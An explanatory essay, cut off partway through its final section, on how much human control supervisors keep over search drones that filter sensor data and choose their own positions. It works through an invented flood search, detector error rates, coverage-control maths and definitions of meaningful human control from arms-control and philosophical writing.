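# Human control over drones that analyse sensor data and choose their own positions

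## What the drones decide and what is left to people

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. In the most familiar setup, a person on the ground steers one drone by radio and watches its live video. The operator may miss things, but everything the camera picks up is shown to a person.

Many newer drones carry a computer that does the first analysis of camera and other sensor data in flight, then sends people detections or summaries instead of all the raw data. This is called onboard analysis. The same computer may also choose where the drone flies or hovers, within limits that people have set, which is called self-positioning. Saying that a drone "decides" means only that its software computes a result and the aircraft acts on it without waiting for anyone's approval.

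When drones choose their own positions, the person on the ground becomes a supervisor who sets goals, watches and can step in, but does not steer each aircraft. *FleetScape* (2026), a study in which six experienced pilots managed simulated fleets of up to 15 drones, links this change of role to the growth of fleets. Drones form a swarm when they coordinate largely among themselves and people direct them as a group. Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains that each drone in a swarm follows fairly simple local rules, and that complex behaviour appears only in the group. *Drone swarms*, an overview from the Swedish research institute RISE, lists defence, forest fires, sea rescue and flood monitoring among the uses.

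Meaningful human control is, roughly, control that lets people understand, shape and answer for what a system does. Whether a supervisor has it depends a good deal on which decisions the drones make.

### A flood search with four drones

In this invented case, a river has flooded a low-lying district at the edge of a town, and some residents have not got out. The fire service launches four unarmed drones. Drones 1, 2 and 3 search, each with a camera and an onboard person detector. Drone 4 is a relay node. It chooses a position from which it can pass radio messages between the other drones and the ground, because a row of apartment blocks stands between the flooded streets and the command post. One supervisor sits at the command post with a map on a laptop and a radio to the boat crews.

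The operator has drawn the boundary of the search and marked a care home and a street of bungalows as urgent. These priorities form an importance map, which the software uses to work out where each drone should go.

Published research describes similar systems. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) uses DroneResponse, a research system that shows four drones on one map and runs person detection on the drones. It also streams video, which the flood drones mostly cannot do. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026), a software agent pairs idle drones with search cells, and each drone reports how many victims its onboard model detected.

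### From the camera to the map

Suppose a man in a brown coat is sitting still on a garage roof as drone 2 passes over.

A person seen from 100 m or more covers only a few pixels of a drone's camera frame (Venkat and Anjali, 2026, *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*), and the drone may not run its detector on that frame at all. The system in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) took in 15 frames a second and ran its detector on about a third of them.

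If the detector does run, it marks the patches of the image that resemble a person and gives each one a confidence score. The detector is a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise people from above, and the score measures resemblance to those pictures. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that someone is there only if somebody has calibrated the scores by checking them against real outcomes and correcting them. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) puts a confidence value in every message from the drone and states that it is uncalibrated.

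The software usually makes the next decision, whether to send or discard, by comparing the score with a threshold that people chose beforehand. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) set their thresholds on clear images and kept them fixed for every test, because a team in the field has to choose one threshold before a mission and cannot retune it partway through.

What leaves the drone varies a lot from design to design:

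- Venkat and Anjali's person-detection design sends the 16 highest-scoring patches of each frame as small pictures, and a larger model on the ground scores them again. At two frames a second this takes about 2.5 Mbit/s per drone, or 9.9 for four.
- Xu's drone sends event records that average 25 bytes, with positions after them and pictures last, so a narrowing link costs the ground its pictures first. The operator shapes the filter in advance through a "mission card", a standing request that names the events, kinds of object and regions of interest. One setting on the card can change in mid-flight for 9 bytes.

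In the last step, software on the ground puts a marker on the supervisor's map, with a thumbnail if a picture came through. Longo warns against treating such a display as a direct view of the scene, because what operators see is "already filtered, fused, scored and prioritised".

### Why the analysis happens in the air

The plainest reason is bandwidth. The compressed video from one of the flights in Venkat and Anjali's gated-sensing study ran at 7.7 Mbit/s. Xu designs for links that carry about one megabit per second at best and a few kilobits at worst. Four live streams will not fit through that. (The 16-patch design would not fit either, and Venkat and Anjali are careful to say that they have not measured whether it saves anything over compressed frames.)

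Delay also matters, because a drone that must wait for a distant computer before it turns will turn late, and if the link drops it will get no answer. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes the military version of this problem. The most capable models need more computing power than small drones can carry, so the drones must reach them over links that an enemy can jam. Models small enough to run on board avoid the jamming but can do less. In the flood, apartment blocks and a dead phone mast have much the same effect as jamming. Civil projects also have reason to process data on board. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) presents a system that streams video from the drone, and its authors plan to move the processing on board for areas without communication.

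Xu's software processed 4.5 frames a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer commonly used for this purpose. At that rate, the share of events it detected fell from 69% to 28%.

The supervisor sees nothing that the software discards and has no list of it. In the gated-sensing study, a drone's software sent less than 5 kilobytes during 211 seconds over a car park. It reported one of four events that the researchers had staged, and none after they corrected an error in how it measured speed. The researchers traced the three original misses, which looked the same from the ground because the software sent nothing about any of them. The software never registered two people handing something over as objects to follow. A pickup truck stood in the wrong place for the whole flight, long enough for the software to learn that a vehicle there was normal. A dark car had an evidence score of 3.19,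 just short of the 3.81 needed for a report.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this kind of failure silent because a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks just like a frame with nobody in it. When they darkened search images to the level of a dim dusk, all three detectors they tried found no one. On 300 real night images, detection picked out 2 of 759 people. Even by day, a detector may well miss the man in the brown coat on the garage roof. When Venkat and Anjali filmed a motionless person in ordinary clothes from 60 m and higher, neither of their detectors ranked that person among the top 16 patches in more than 7.5% of samples. The clips were few and showed one person at one site, so the figure is rough.

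Designers have partial remedies. The gated-sensing software sends regular "heartbeat" signals so that people don't mistake silence for a failed radio. Xu's drone sends a "withheld" record when it lacks the data to judge, which separates "nothing happened" from "could not tell". Neither helps when the detector runs normally, on data that the system treats as sufficient, and still misses the man.

### Three reasons for a drone to move

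A drone in the flood may change position to see better, to keep a radio link alive, or because it has lost one.

A drone that chooses its own vantage point decides where its sensor looks, including which street to search next and how high and fast to fly. In DroneResponse, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower. A drone there also switches from searching to tracking once it has detected a person with enough confidence, and then follows that person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang included a simulated case in which a drone mistook a ball for a person and tracked it. The recognition error put the drone in the wrong place, and it did not search the area it would have covered next. Over a larger area, coverage control positions several drones according to how much each part matters, and *Multi-UAV Flood Monitoring via CVT with Gaussian Mixture of Density Functions* (2025) applies this method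 to floods.

A relay needs a position with good radio paths, and that position may offer a poor view. In *Autonomous Vision-Aided UAV Positioning for Obstacle-Aware Wireless Connectivity* (2025), the drone finds the region close enough to all its users, then tests candidate points there for a clear straight line to each user. A relay may also keep moving, as in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026), where relay drones reposition as the people or vehicles they serve move. Drone 4 does not search for anyone, but its position determines which findings reach the supervisor.

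People choose a drone's fallback, the action it takes when the link fails, in advance. According to *GCS Failsafe*, the ArduPilot autopilot software by default triggers the preset action after five seconds without a signal from the ground station. That action may be to do nothing, to land or to return to the launch point. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, which covers the PX4 autopilot, also lists holding position, stopping the motors and ending the flight outright. For most failures, a PX4 drone first hovers or circles for a set time so that the user can notice and override the action. If two failures call for different actions, the drone takes the more severe one.

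These seemingly minor settings can have serious consequences in a flood. "Land" is a reasonable choice above a field, but above a flooded street it loses the drone. If drone 4 flies home on a low battery, the search drones behind the apartment blocks lose their link and start their own fallbacks.

None of these choices is a decision to use force. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A drone does not meet that definition just by flying itself to a good viewpoint. The directive covers armed platforms, and at least one edition expressly excludes "unarmed, unmanned platforms", according to the standards retailer GlobalSpec. The wording may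 have changed since then. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

The separation between looking and acting is less clear in war than in a flood, because an unarmed drone's report can start a chain of events that ends in a strike. CSIS wants that whole chain to be defined as a weapon system. Still, choosing where to look and choosing to attack are different decisions, and different people may be accountable for them.

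### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves, so, for example, no boat leaves until the supervisor sends it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own decisions while a person watches and can intervene, as when drone 2 picks its next street and the supervisor can redirect it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the system acts, as when drone 3 has lost its link and is flying home.

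Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. Its example of a weapon with nobody in the loop is the V2U, a Russian munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Anduril's Altius drone, another of its examples, can carry out a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The labels therefore fit particular decisions better than whole machines, and one flood search includes decisions of all three kinds.

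A supervisor on the loop needs situation awareness. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, following the psychologist Mica Endsley, divide this into perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, the supervisor perceives that drone 3 has stopped advancing, understands that it is following someone along an embankment, and foresees that its last two streets will still be unsearched at dusk.

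She can trust the detector too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than is warranted. She might send a boat to a marker even though the thumbnail plainly shows a floating tarpaulin, or treat a street as empty because no marker appeared there. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as good as the alternative. After the detector marks two tarpaulins, she might ignore it for the rest of the afternoon and rely on glimpses of video, even though it has been finding more people than she has.

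### Who decides what in the flood search

The table follows the search roughly in order of time. "Preset" means that people fixed the rule before take-off and the software applies it.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Can the supervisor step in at that moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Which pictures the detector learns from | Its developers, long before the flood | No |
| Score threshold, and how much each drone may send | Developers or the fire service, before take-off | Only if the system accepts changes in flight |
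| Fallback actions, waiting times and battery limits | Fire service, before take-off | Not once the link is gone |
| Search boundary and weights on the importance map | Supervisor | Yes |
| Which drone serves as relay | Supervisor | Yes |
| Which street each drone searches next | Coordinating software | Yes, by redirecting a drone |
| Height and speed over that street | Software on the drone | Yes, if she notices |
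| Where the relay hovers | Software on drone 4 | Yes, while the link holds |
| Which frames the detector examines | Preset schedule | No |
| Whether a patch looks like a person | Onboard detector | Only for patches that reach her |
| Whether to send or discard a patch | Onboard software, by the preset threshold | No, she never learns of the discarded ones |
| What goes first when the link narrows | Onboard software, by preset priority | No |
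| Whether to stop searching and follow someone | Software on the drone | Yes |
| How prominently a marker appears on the map | Ground software | She can look elsewhere on the map |
| What to do when the link fails | Software on the drone, by preset rule | Only if contact returns in time |
| Whether a marker is really a person | Supervisor | Her own decision |
| Where to send a boat, and whom to reach first | Supervisor | Her own decision |
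| When a street counts as searched, and when to stop | Supervisor | Her own decision |

Her decisions at the bottom of the table differ in how much evidence she has and whether a mistake would be discovered. When she sends a boat, she has a marker and perhaps a picture to go on, and the crew will soon find out whether she was right. She has only a flight track and the absence of markers to go on when she declares the garage street searched. If the detector missed the man in the brown coat, no boat will go there and discover the mistake.

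## How filtering and positioning shape what the supervisor sees

The missed man in the brown coat is a single case. To estimate how many people a whole search will miss, and how many false markers the supervisor will have to sort through, an engineer needs the detector's error rates and some idea of how rare people are in the pictures. The drones' positions also matter, because the detector can only work on pictures the drones have taken.

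### Twenty people in 20,000 tiles

Detection software often cuts a large aerial photograph into tiles, because a distant person would almost disappear if the whole photograph were shrunk to the size the detector accepts. Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut their largest photographs into 20 tiles each, so 1,000 such photographs would make 20,000 tiles. Suppose 20 of those tiles show a person, and the detector has a sensitivity, or recall, of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This means it finds 90% of the people and wrongly marks one in 200 empty tiles.

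The detector then marks 18 of the 20 tiles with people, and the supervisor never sees the other two. It also marks 0.5% of the 19,980 empty tiles, or about 100. She therefore gets about 118 alerts, of which about 15% are correct.

A detector that wrongly flags only one in 200 empty tiles still produces mostly false alerts, because there are 999 empty tiles for every tile with a person in it, and about five of those trigger an alert. Statisticians call the share of tiles with a person the base rate, and when it is this low, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than real finds.

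Two of the 19,882 tiles without an alert show a person, so the chance that a given one does is about 1 in 10,000, down from 1 in 1,000 before the search. The absence of markers is therefore evidence that a street is empty, provided that the sensitivity really is 90%.

A detector's published precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is a poor guide to its precision in a search unless people are as rare in the test pictures as in the search. In AegisBench, a detector called Faster R-CNN reached 97% precision on SARD, a set of drone pictures in which actors play lost or injured people. It made 33 false detections in 862 pictures, but those pictures contain 1,097 people. If one picture in a thousand showed a person, and the detector made false detections at the same rate, about 2% of its alerts would be right.

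### What current detectors manage in a new place

The 90% and 0.5% in the worked case are optimistic. Venkat and Anjali trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on photographs from some mountain locations, set its threshold using another location, and tested it on new ones. With the stricter of two thresholds, it found 45% of people and made 0.87 false detections per picture. The looser threshold raised the share of people found to 53% but nearly doubled false detections, to 1.68 per picture.

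The table applies their figures to 1,000 pictures with 20 people in them.

| Detector | People found, of 20 | False detections | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| YOLO11n, colour, stricter threshold | 9 | 870 | 1% |
| YOLO11n, colour, looser threshold | 11 | 1,680 | 0.6% |
| YOLO11n, colour, stricter threshold, second check on the ground | 11 | 640 | 2% |
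| YOLO11n, thermal | 11 | 140 | 7% |

These are detections in single frames, so a rock mistaken for a person in ten frames counts ten times. Software that merges repeats would put fewer markers on the map. The thermal row comes from a different collection with smaller pictures, so it does not show that a thermal camera would do this much better on the same mountainside.

Venkat and Anjali are confident that the second check, in which the ground model rescores the 16 best patches, finds more people, but not that it reduces false detections, which fell at only six of 15 locations. The limit of 16 patches also means that some people the detector marked are missed, because the ground model cannot recover someone whose patch stayed on the drone. The person was somewhere in the detector's marked patches in 81% of cases, but among the best 16 in 71%.

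The team had set the stricter threshold to give 0.5 false detections per picture, but it gave 1.7 times as many in the new locations. In an earlier run of the same procedure, the rate reached 3.4 times the target. At that rate, the 100 false alerts in the worked case would become 340, and only 5% of alerts would be right. A fire service that tests its threshold on a training ground should expect a different number of false alarms over a flooded suburb.

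Sensitivity also varies with conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated several flood conditions on ordinary photographs. Strong sun glare on water raised Faster R-CNN's false detections on SARD from 33 to 655. Muddy water, modelled as a brown tint and a loss of contrast, cut the share of people that three detectors found in high-altitude photographs from 75–79% to 2–16%. Real muddy water may have a different effect, but the drop is so large that nobody should assume a sensitivity measured in clear weather will hold in a flood.

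Flying over the same street twice helps less than it seems to. If misses were independent, a detector with 90% sensitivity would miss 10% of people on one pass and 1% on two. But whatever hid someone on the first pass, such as a brown coat against a garage roof, will probably hide them again on the second. A second pass helps more if conditions such as the angle, light or sensor are different.

Detection can depend on the drone's height, and therefore on where it goes. In footage Venkat and Anjali filmed at one site, one configuration of YOLO11n had a walking person among its top 16 detections in 92% of frames from 117 m, but in only 4% from 9 m. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but a drone that descends for a closer look can evidently lose someone it would have found from above, unless its software also changes how it prepares the image.

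### Where two drones settle on a road

When several drones watch an area together, their software needs a rule for spreading out. Cortés, Martínez and colleagues (2002), in *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks*, gave what became the standard one. They start from a cost, a single number that is low when the drones are close to the places that matter:

$$H = \int_Q \min_i \lVert q - p_i \rVert^2 \, \varphi(q) \, dq$$

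Here $q$ is a place in the area $Q$, $p_i$ is the position of drone $i$, and $\varphi(q)$ is the weight of that place on the importance map. For each place, the software takes the squared distance to the nearest drone and multiplies it by the weight. It then adds up the results for the whole area. Distance stands in for quality of view, on the assumption that a sensor gets worse as things get further away. (The figures for 117 m and 9 m are a warning that this assumption can fail.)

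The drones lower the cost by repeating two steps:

1. Each drone takes charge of every place that is nearer to it than to any other drone. Mathematicians call this region its Voronoi cell.
2. Each drone moves towards the weighted centre of its cell, the point where the cell would balance if importance were weight.

When the drones move, the places nearest to each one change, so they redraw the cells and move again. *Multi-agents adaptive estimation and coverage control using Gaussian regression* (2014) notes that the cost function never rises as they do this, and that the drones approach an arrangement in which each one is at the centre of its cell. A drone needs to know only where its neighbours are, so no central computer has to assign positions. This makes the fleet robust, but it also means that no person or machine has specifically decided that, for example, drone 2 should be at the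 bridge.

Suppose two drones watch a straight 10 km road, and every part of it matters equally. They divide it at 5 km, and each settles in the middle of its half, one at 2.5 km and the other at 7.5 km.

Now suppose that drone 2 mistakes a floating tarpaulin near the far end for a person, and that the software responds by quadrupling the weight of the last 2 km. Drone 2's half now contains 3 km of weight 1, centred on 6.5 km, and 2 km of weight 4, centred on 9 km. The weighted centre is (3 × 6.5 + 8 × 9) / 11, or about 8.3 km, and drone 2 flies there. The dividing point, halfway between the drones, moves from 5 to 5.4 km. Drone 1 now has a longer stretch to watch, so it moves to 2.7 km, which shifts the dividing point again. If $b$ is the dividing point at which both drones are finally at their centres, then

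$$b^2 - 24b + 104 = 0$$

and $b$ is about 5.7 km. The drones settle near 2.8 and 8.5 km.

For someone stranded at the 6 km mark, the false detection increases the distance to the nearest drone from 1.5 km to 2.5 km. Nobody was at the far end, so the even weights were right, and by those weights the new arrangement is 15% worse than the old one. Drone 1 has also moved, although nothing happened on its part of the road, so a supervisor can't tell from Drone 1's pictures why it moved.

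The rule also has a weakness unrelated to false detections. Cortés and colleagues point out that it may stop at an arrangement that no small move can improve, even though a quite different one would be better. When an area has two important parts, the number of drones that end up at each can depend on where they started. A supervisor therefore can't assume that the drones are well placed because they have stopped moving.

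Other methods keep the drones moving. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) uses one in which the robots divide their time among areas in proportion to each area's weight. On the road, the last 2 km would normally get 20% of the time. After the false detection, that stretch has half of the total weight and gets 50% of the time. The drones still visit the other 8 km, but the time spent there drops from 80% to 50%.

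### What it costs to keep the radio link

Neither rule accounts for radio range. To include it, engineers draw the fleet as a communication graph, with a point for each drone and one for the base station, and a line between any two that are within radio range. A drone's finding can reach the supervisor immediately only if a path of lines connects the drone to the base.

Suppose the base station is at the start of the road and every radio has a range of 5.5 km. With even weights, drone 1 is 2.5 km from the base and drone 2 is 5 km from drone 1, so drone 2's findings reach the base through drone 1. After drone 2's mistake about the tarpaulin, its first move widens the gap between the drones to 5.8 km and breaks the connection. The supervisor loses contact with drone 2 just when she would want to look at its pictures. The software could prevent this by stopping drone 2 at 8 km, or a third drone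 could hover between the two as a relay.

Both remedies limit the search, because a drone that has to stay in range cannot go to the best viewpoint if it lies out of range, and each drone used as a relay leaves one fewer to search. With a radio range of 1 km, a drone searching 3.5 km from the base needs three relays, so a fleet of four has only one drone looking for people. Relays also have to choose which users to serve. The training reward in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* has one weight for how many ground users the relays cover and another for how well they serve them.

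*Connectivity considerations for mission planning of a search and rescue drone team* (Yanmaz Adam, 2020) used simulation to measure the trade-off between searching quickly and staying in radio contact. Up to 50 drones searched a square 4 km across for one stationary person, and the mission was complete only when the base had been told of the find. Some fleets planned their routes only to cover the ground quickly. With a radio range of 500 m, those on fixed routes had only about a 20% chance of being in contact with the base when they detected the person, and the base usually got the news when the drone flew home. Fleets that steered to stay connected took longer to spread out and find the person, but when there were few drones, they completed the mission in less than half the time of the others. With many drones the difference disappeared, because the drones were close enough together to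 stay connected anyway.

Most of these runs assumed perfect detection within 500 m and a radio that works only up to a fixed distance. Yanmaz Adam loosened each assumption in turn and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same, though real buildings and detectors could still change it.

Being connected at one moment is also a weak requirement. *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026) lists four measures of how well connected a drone network is, including k-connectivity, which measures how many drones the network can lose before it splits. The flood search has a single relay, drone 4, and losing it would cut off the drones behind the apartment blocks. Passing messages from one search drone to the next avoids this dependence, but *Communication-Aware UAV Spatio-Temporal Relay Cooperation and Planning in Complex Urban Environments* (2026)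 explains that the links between fast-moving drones keep changing, which makes it hard for ordinary routing methods to keep a path open.

Some designs tolerate broken links by sending reports later. In *GLIDE* (2025), a search system in which drones report to a ground vehicle, each detection takes less than a kilobyte. A drone that loses its connection stores its detections and sends them when it is back in range. An empty area on the supervisor's map may therefore also mean that a drone has detected something there but is still out of range.

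*DORA* (Diller, Cladera and colleagues, 2026) lets each drone decide when to interrupt its search to share information. The drone estimates what information each teammate has and scores how far this differs from its own on a scale from 0 to 1. Old sightings count for less if the object may have moved since, and different kinds of object carry different weights. When the score passes a threshold, the drone leaves its search route and flies to meet the teammate. The threshold can range from 0, which always puts informing teammates first, to 1, which always puts searching first. Compared with schedules that trigger communication by elapsed time, this method cut by up to 75% the delay between the first sighting of an object and its identification by a drone able to identify it.

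The weights can matter as much as the threshold. In the tests, the base station's weight for buildings was zero, so sightings of buildings did not affect whether the base was judged to need an update. This was presumably intentional. In a flood, someone who set a weight to zero by mistake would get the same result and have no reason to notice it.

### When a detection moves the drones

Detection and positioning form a loop. A detection changes the importance map, and the drones move in response. They then take different pictures from their new positions, which produce the next detections.

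Drone 2 has moved towards the far end of the road because of the tarpaulin, so it takes more pictures there. If the tarpaulin still looks like a person, each new picture may produce another detection, and software that treats every detection as new evidence will raise the weight again. Something similar happened in Venkat and Anjali's gated-sensing system. On one flight, its image-and-text model gave 12 answers, but the software reused each answer until the next one arrived, so it added to its evidence scores 1,443 times, or about 120 times per answer.

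Misses also feed back, and they are harder to notice. Many search planners keep a probability for each part of the area and lower it whenever a drone looks there and finds nothing. Khosravi, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System*, plan the path of a missing-person search by Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for updating of this kind. Say that the planner gives a street a 30% chance of holding the missing person, and that a drone flies over and reports nothing. If the detector's sensitivity is 90%, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance falls to

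$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%$$

and the drones rightly go elsewhere. But with a sensitivity of 7.5%, the best that Venkat and Anjali saw for a motionless person in ordinary clothes, the chance should have fallen only to 28%. The formula is correct in both cases. A planner that assumes 90% will send the drones away from a street that it has hardly searched, and they may not come back.

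The gated-sensing software also had a smaller version of this problem. Once its evidence about an object had fallen far enough, it stopped examining that object, so an early wrong answer could prevent the closer look that would have corrected it. On a flight over a quiet scene, this rule accounted for 1,272 of the 2,003 times the software skipped a closer look.

Feedback can also correct errors. *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests*, by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, reports tests of a drone that combines thermal images from along its path to see through foliage. It found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments. In some experiments, the drone used its first, uncertain detections to decide where to look again instead of following a fixed path. JKU's *Advancements in Search and Rescue Drone Technology* describes this as the drone choosing its own route from its own measurements.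 The drone found 30 of 34 people on fixed paths, which leaves eight of eight for the adaptive flights. Eight is too few to show that the adaptive flights were better, but the design has an obvious advantage over the road example because the drone goes back to check its detections, and the new images can provide evidence against a false one.

The drones' response to a detection therefore matters. *Dynamic Multi-UAV Path Planning for Multi-Target Search and Connectivity* (2024) compares three responses. In the first, the drones keep to their planned routes and report when they can. In the second, they also keep to their routes, and extra drones take off to watch whatever they have found. In the third, a search drone stays with the find and the software replans the other drones' routes. The less adaptive responses found everyone sooner, but the more adaptive ones kept the drones and the people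 they had found in much better contact with the ground. Under the third response, a false detection takes a drone away from the search to watch an object such as a tarpaulin.

### The settings people can change

People can act on this loop at several points, some before take-off and some during the flight.

Lowering the detection threshold, the most familiar setting, finds more people but produces more false alerts. The right balance depends on how many alerts the supervisor can check and on the consequences of a wasted boat trip. Experiments have measured how people cope with both missed detections and false alerts. A service could also use separate thresholds, showing the supervisor weak detections but allowing only strong ones to move a drone.

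The importance map gives people more control. Meyer and colleagues built a touchscreen on which an operator paints the areas to explore and the areas to avoid. The command does not depend on how many robots are available, and it stays in force until the operator repaints the map, which she can do at any time. This frees her for other work, but the robots will keep following an outdated map if she forgets about it. If detections can also change the map, people should be able to limit the size of the change. If the tarpaulin had only doubled the weight of the last 2 km, the drones would have settled at 2.7 and 8.1 km. The gap between them would have stayed just under 5.5 km, and the supervisor would have kept her link. People could also make the extra weight expire unless a second look confirms the find.

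Some limits should not depend on weights. A boundary keeps drones inside the search area, or out of a rescue helicopter's path, however promising the area beyond it looks on the map. A boundary can also limit what the detector learns to treat as normal. To prevent cases like the pickup that came to look normal, Venkat and Anjali suggest that the operator mark regions where a parked vehicle is never ordinary. They also suggest having the detector learn what is normal from data that people believe to be clean, and then freezing what it has learned.

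Yanmaz Adam's planner has a single weight between 0 and 1 that shifts the fleet from staying connected by radio to spreading out, and Diller and colleagues' threshold has a similar effect. The supervisor must choose between hearing about finds promptly and covering the ground sooner.

Reserved exploration means keeping part of the fleet, or part of its time, outside the loop. One of Yanmaz Adam's planners assigns a chosen number of drones to fly fixed routes over the whole area while the rest maintain the radio link. Because the routes are fixed, a false detection cannot divert those drones and a miss cannot make the software skip a street. But the reserve has to target the stage that causes the misses. In one of Venkat and Anjali's systems, a quick filter picks out promising spots for a small detector, and on one frame in ten the detector also checks the whole picture for people the filter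 missed. These checks increased computation by half but raised the share of people found only from 10.4% to 10.5%. The filter was already keeping 91% of the people, so most of the misses came from the detector, which missed the same people again.

Finally, people can ask for raw data: whole pictures that the drones send at random, whatever the detector made of them. It would be a mistake to expect these to turn up the missing. In the 20,000-tile case, a supervisor who looked through 200 random tiles without an alert would have about a 2% chance of seeing either of the two people the detector missed. She would, however, see quickly that the light was going, or that the water was full of glare, and could stop treating the absence of markers as evidence. (For darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest that the drone simply measure the light and raise the alarm itself.)

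Raw pictures are most useful when they show someone whose position the team already knows. Venkat and Anjali describe how researchers ran a detector over 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of people on a standard benchmark, but in these frames it marked bushes and rocks as people and missed members of the search team. In a flood, the team could check a detector during the search by seeing whether it finds the boat crews.

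## Theories of what makes control meaningful

The supervisor in the flood search drew the boundary, weighted the map and decided where to send boats. She did not choose where drone 2 hovered, and she never saw a picture of the man in the brown coat. Whether she controlled the search depends on what control is for, and writers on the subject disagree about that. Arms-control campaigners want a person to apply the law to each use of force. Philosophers mostly want somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the outcome. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes "meaningful human control" to mean the kind of control that avoids situations in which nobody is responsible. Others want control to reduce the number of people harmed.

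### Definitions written for weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016), the British non-profit organisation that coined it, starts from two premises. Most people reject the idea of a machine applying force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer shows a signal, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any real sense. The organisation then lists four elements of control:

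- technology that behaves predictably, rarely fails, and makes sense to the people who use it
- accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate
- human judgement and action at the right time, with a chance to intervene later
- accountability, both for the commander and for those who produce and maintain the technology

Article 36 argues that, in equally complex places, a machine is under less control when it operates alone over a larger area or for longer, because people come and go and the commander's purpose may change. With the same drones and software, the supervisor has less control if she weights her map at noon and leaves the drones to search the whole district until dusk than if she covers a few streets at a time and revises the weights every 20 minutes.

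The organisation Article 36 also fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack". The law of war requires people to judge each attack, so one judgement could then cover a whole series of strikes. A search can go wrong in the same way if one decision to search a district is treated as covering the dozens of decisions about whether each street is clear, which matter most to people stranded on roofs.

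In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from how armed forces already fight. They imagine someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as in control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether to fire. They conclude that meaningful control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to be sure that the action is lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained.

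The word "enough" is deliberately modest. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that a catapult's stone could not be recalled in flight. Almost no past use of force would meet the group's standard, so it does little to identify what autonomy changes. Requiring full awareness would be equally unhelpful for rescue drones, since no incident commander has ever known everything about a flooded district.

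By this test, a supervisor is like the pilot if she considers a marker, its thumbnail and what she knows about the street before sending a boat. If the markers came without pictures and she sent a boat to every one, she would be closer to the person with the light bulb.

US policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that this wording covers the full range of military systems and leaves people responsible even for autonomous ones. One of her examples is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. They still monitor the launch closely and remain responsible for the aircraft.

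Appropriate judgement may therefore require no human input for some decisions. Horowitz and Scharre list what the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive required instead, including realistic tests, an interface that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits and training. The directive concerns weapons, so it applies to the flood only by analogy. Software could reasonably set a drone's height while a person chooses between the care home and the bungalows, but the word "appropriate" does not settle which decisions belong in which group.

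### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of human responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

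A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and still be unable to. The process that governs his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Ownership of a process is separate from its responsiveness to reasons. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen the coin as a way of deciding, and can't blame it for the result.

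Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond one person's mind to include the machines people act through. In the flood, the process that determines whether a boat goes to the garage includes the detector, its threshold, the radio link, the map and the supervisor. Their tracking and tracing conditions adapt the earlier requirements of responding to reasons and ownership, respectively.

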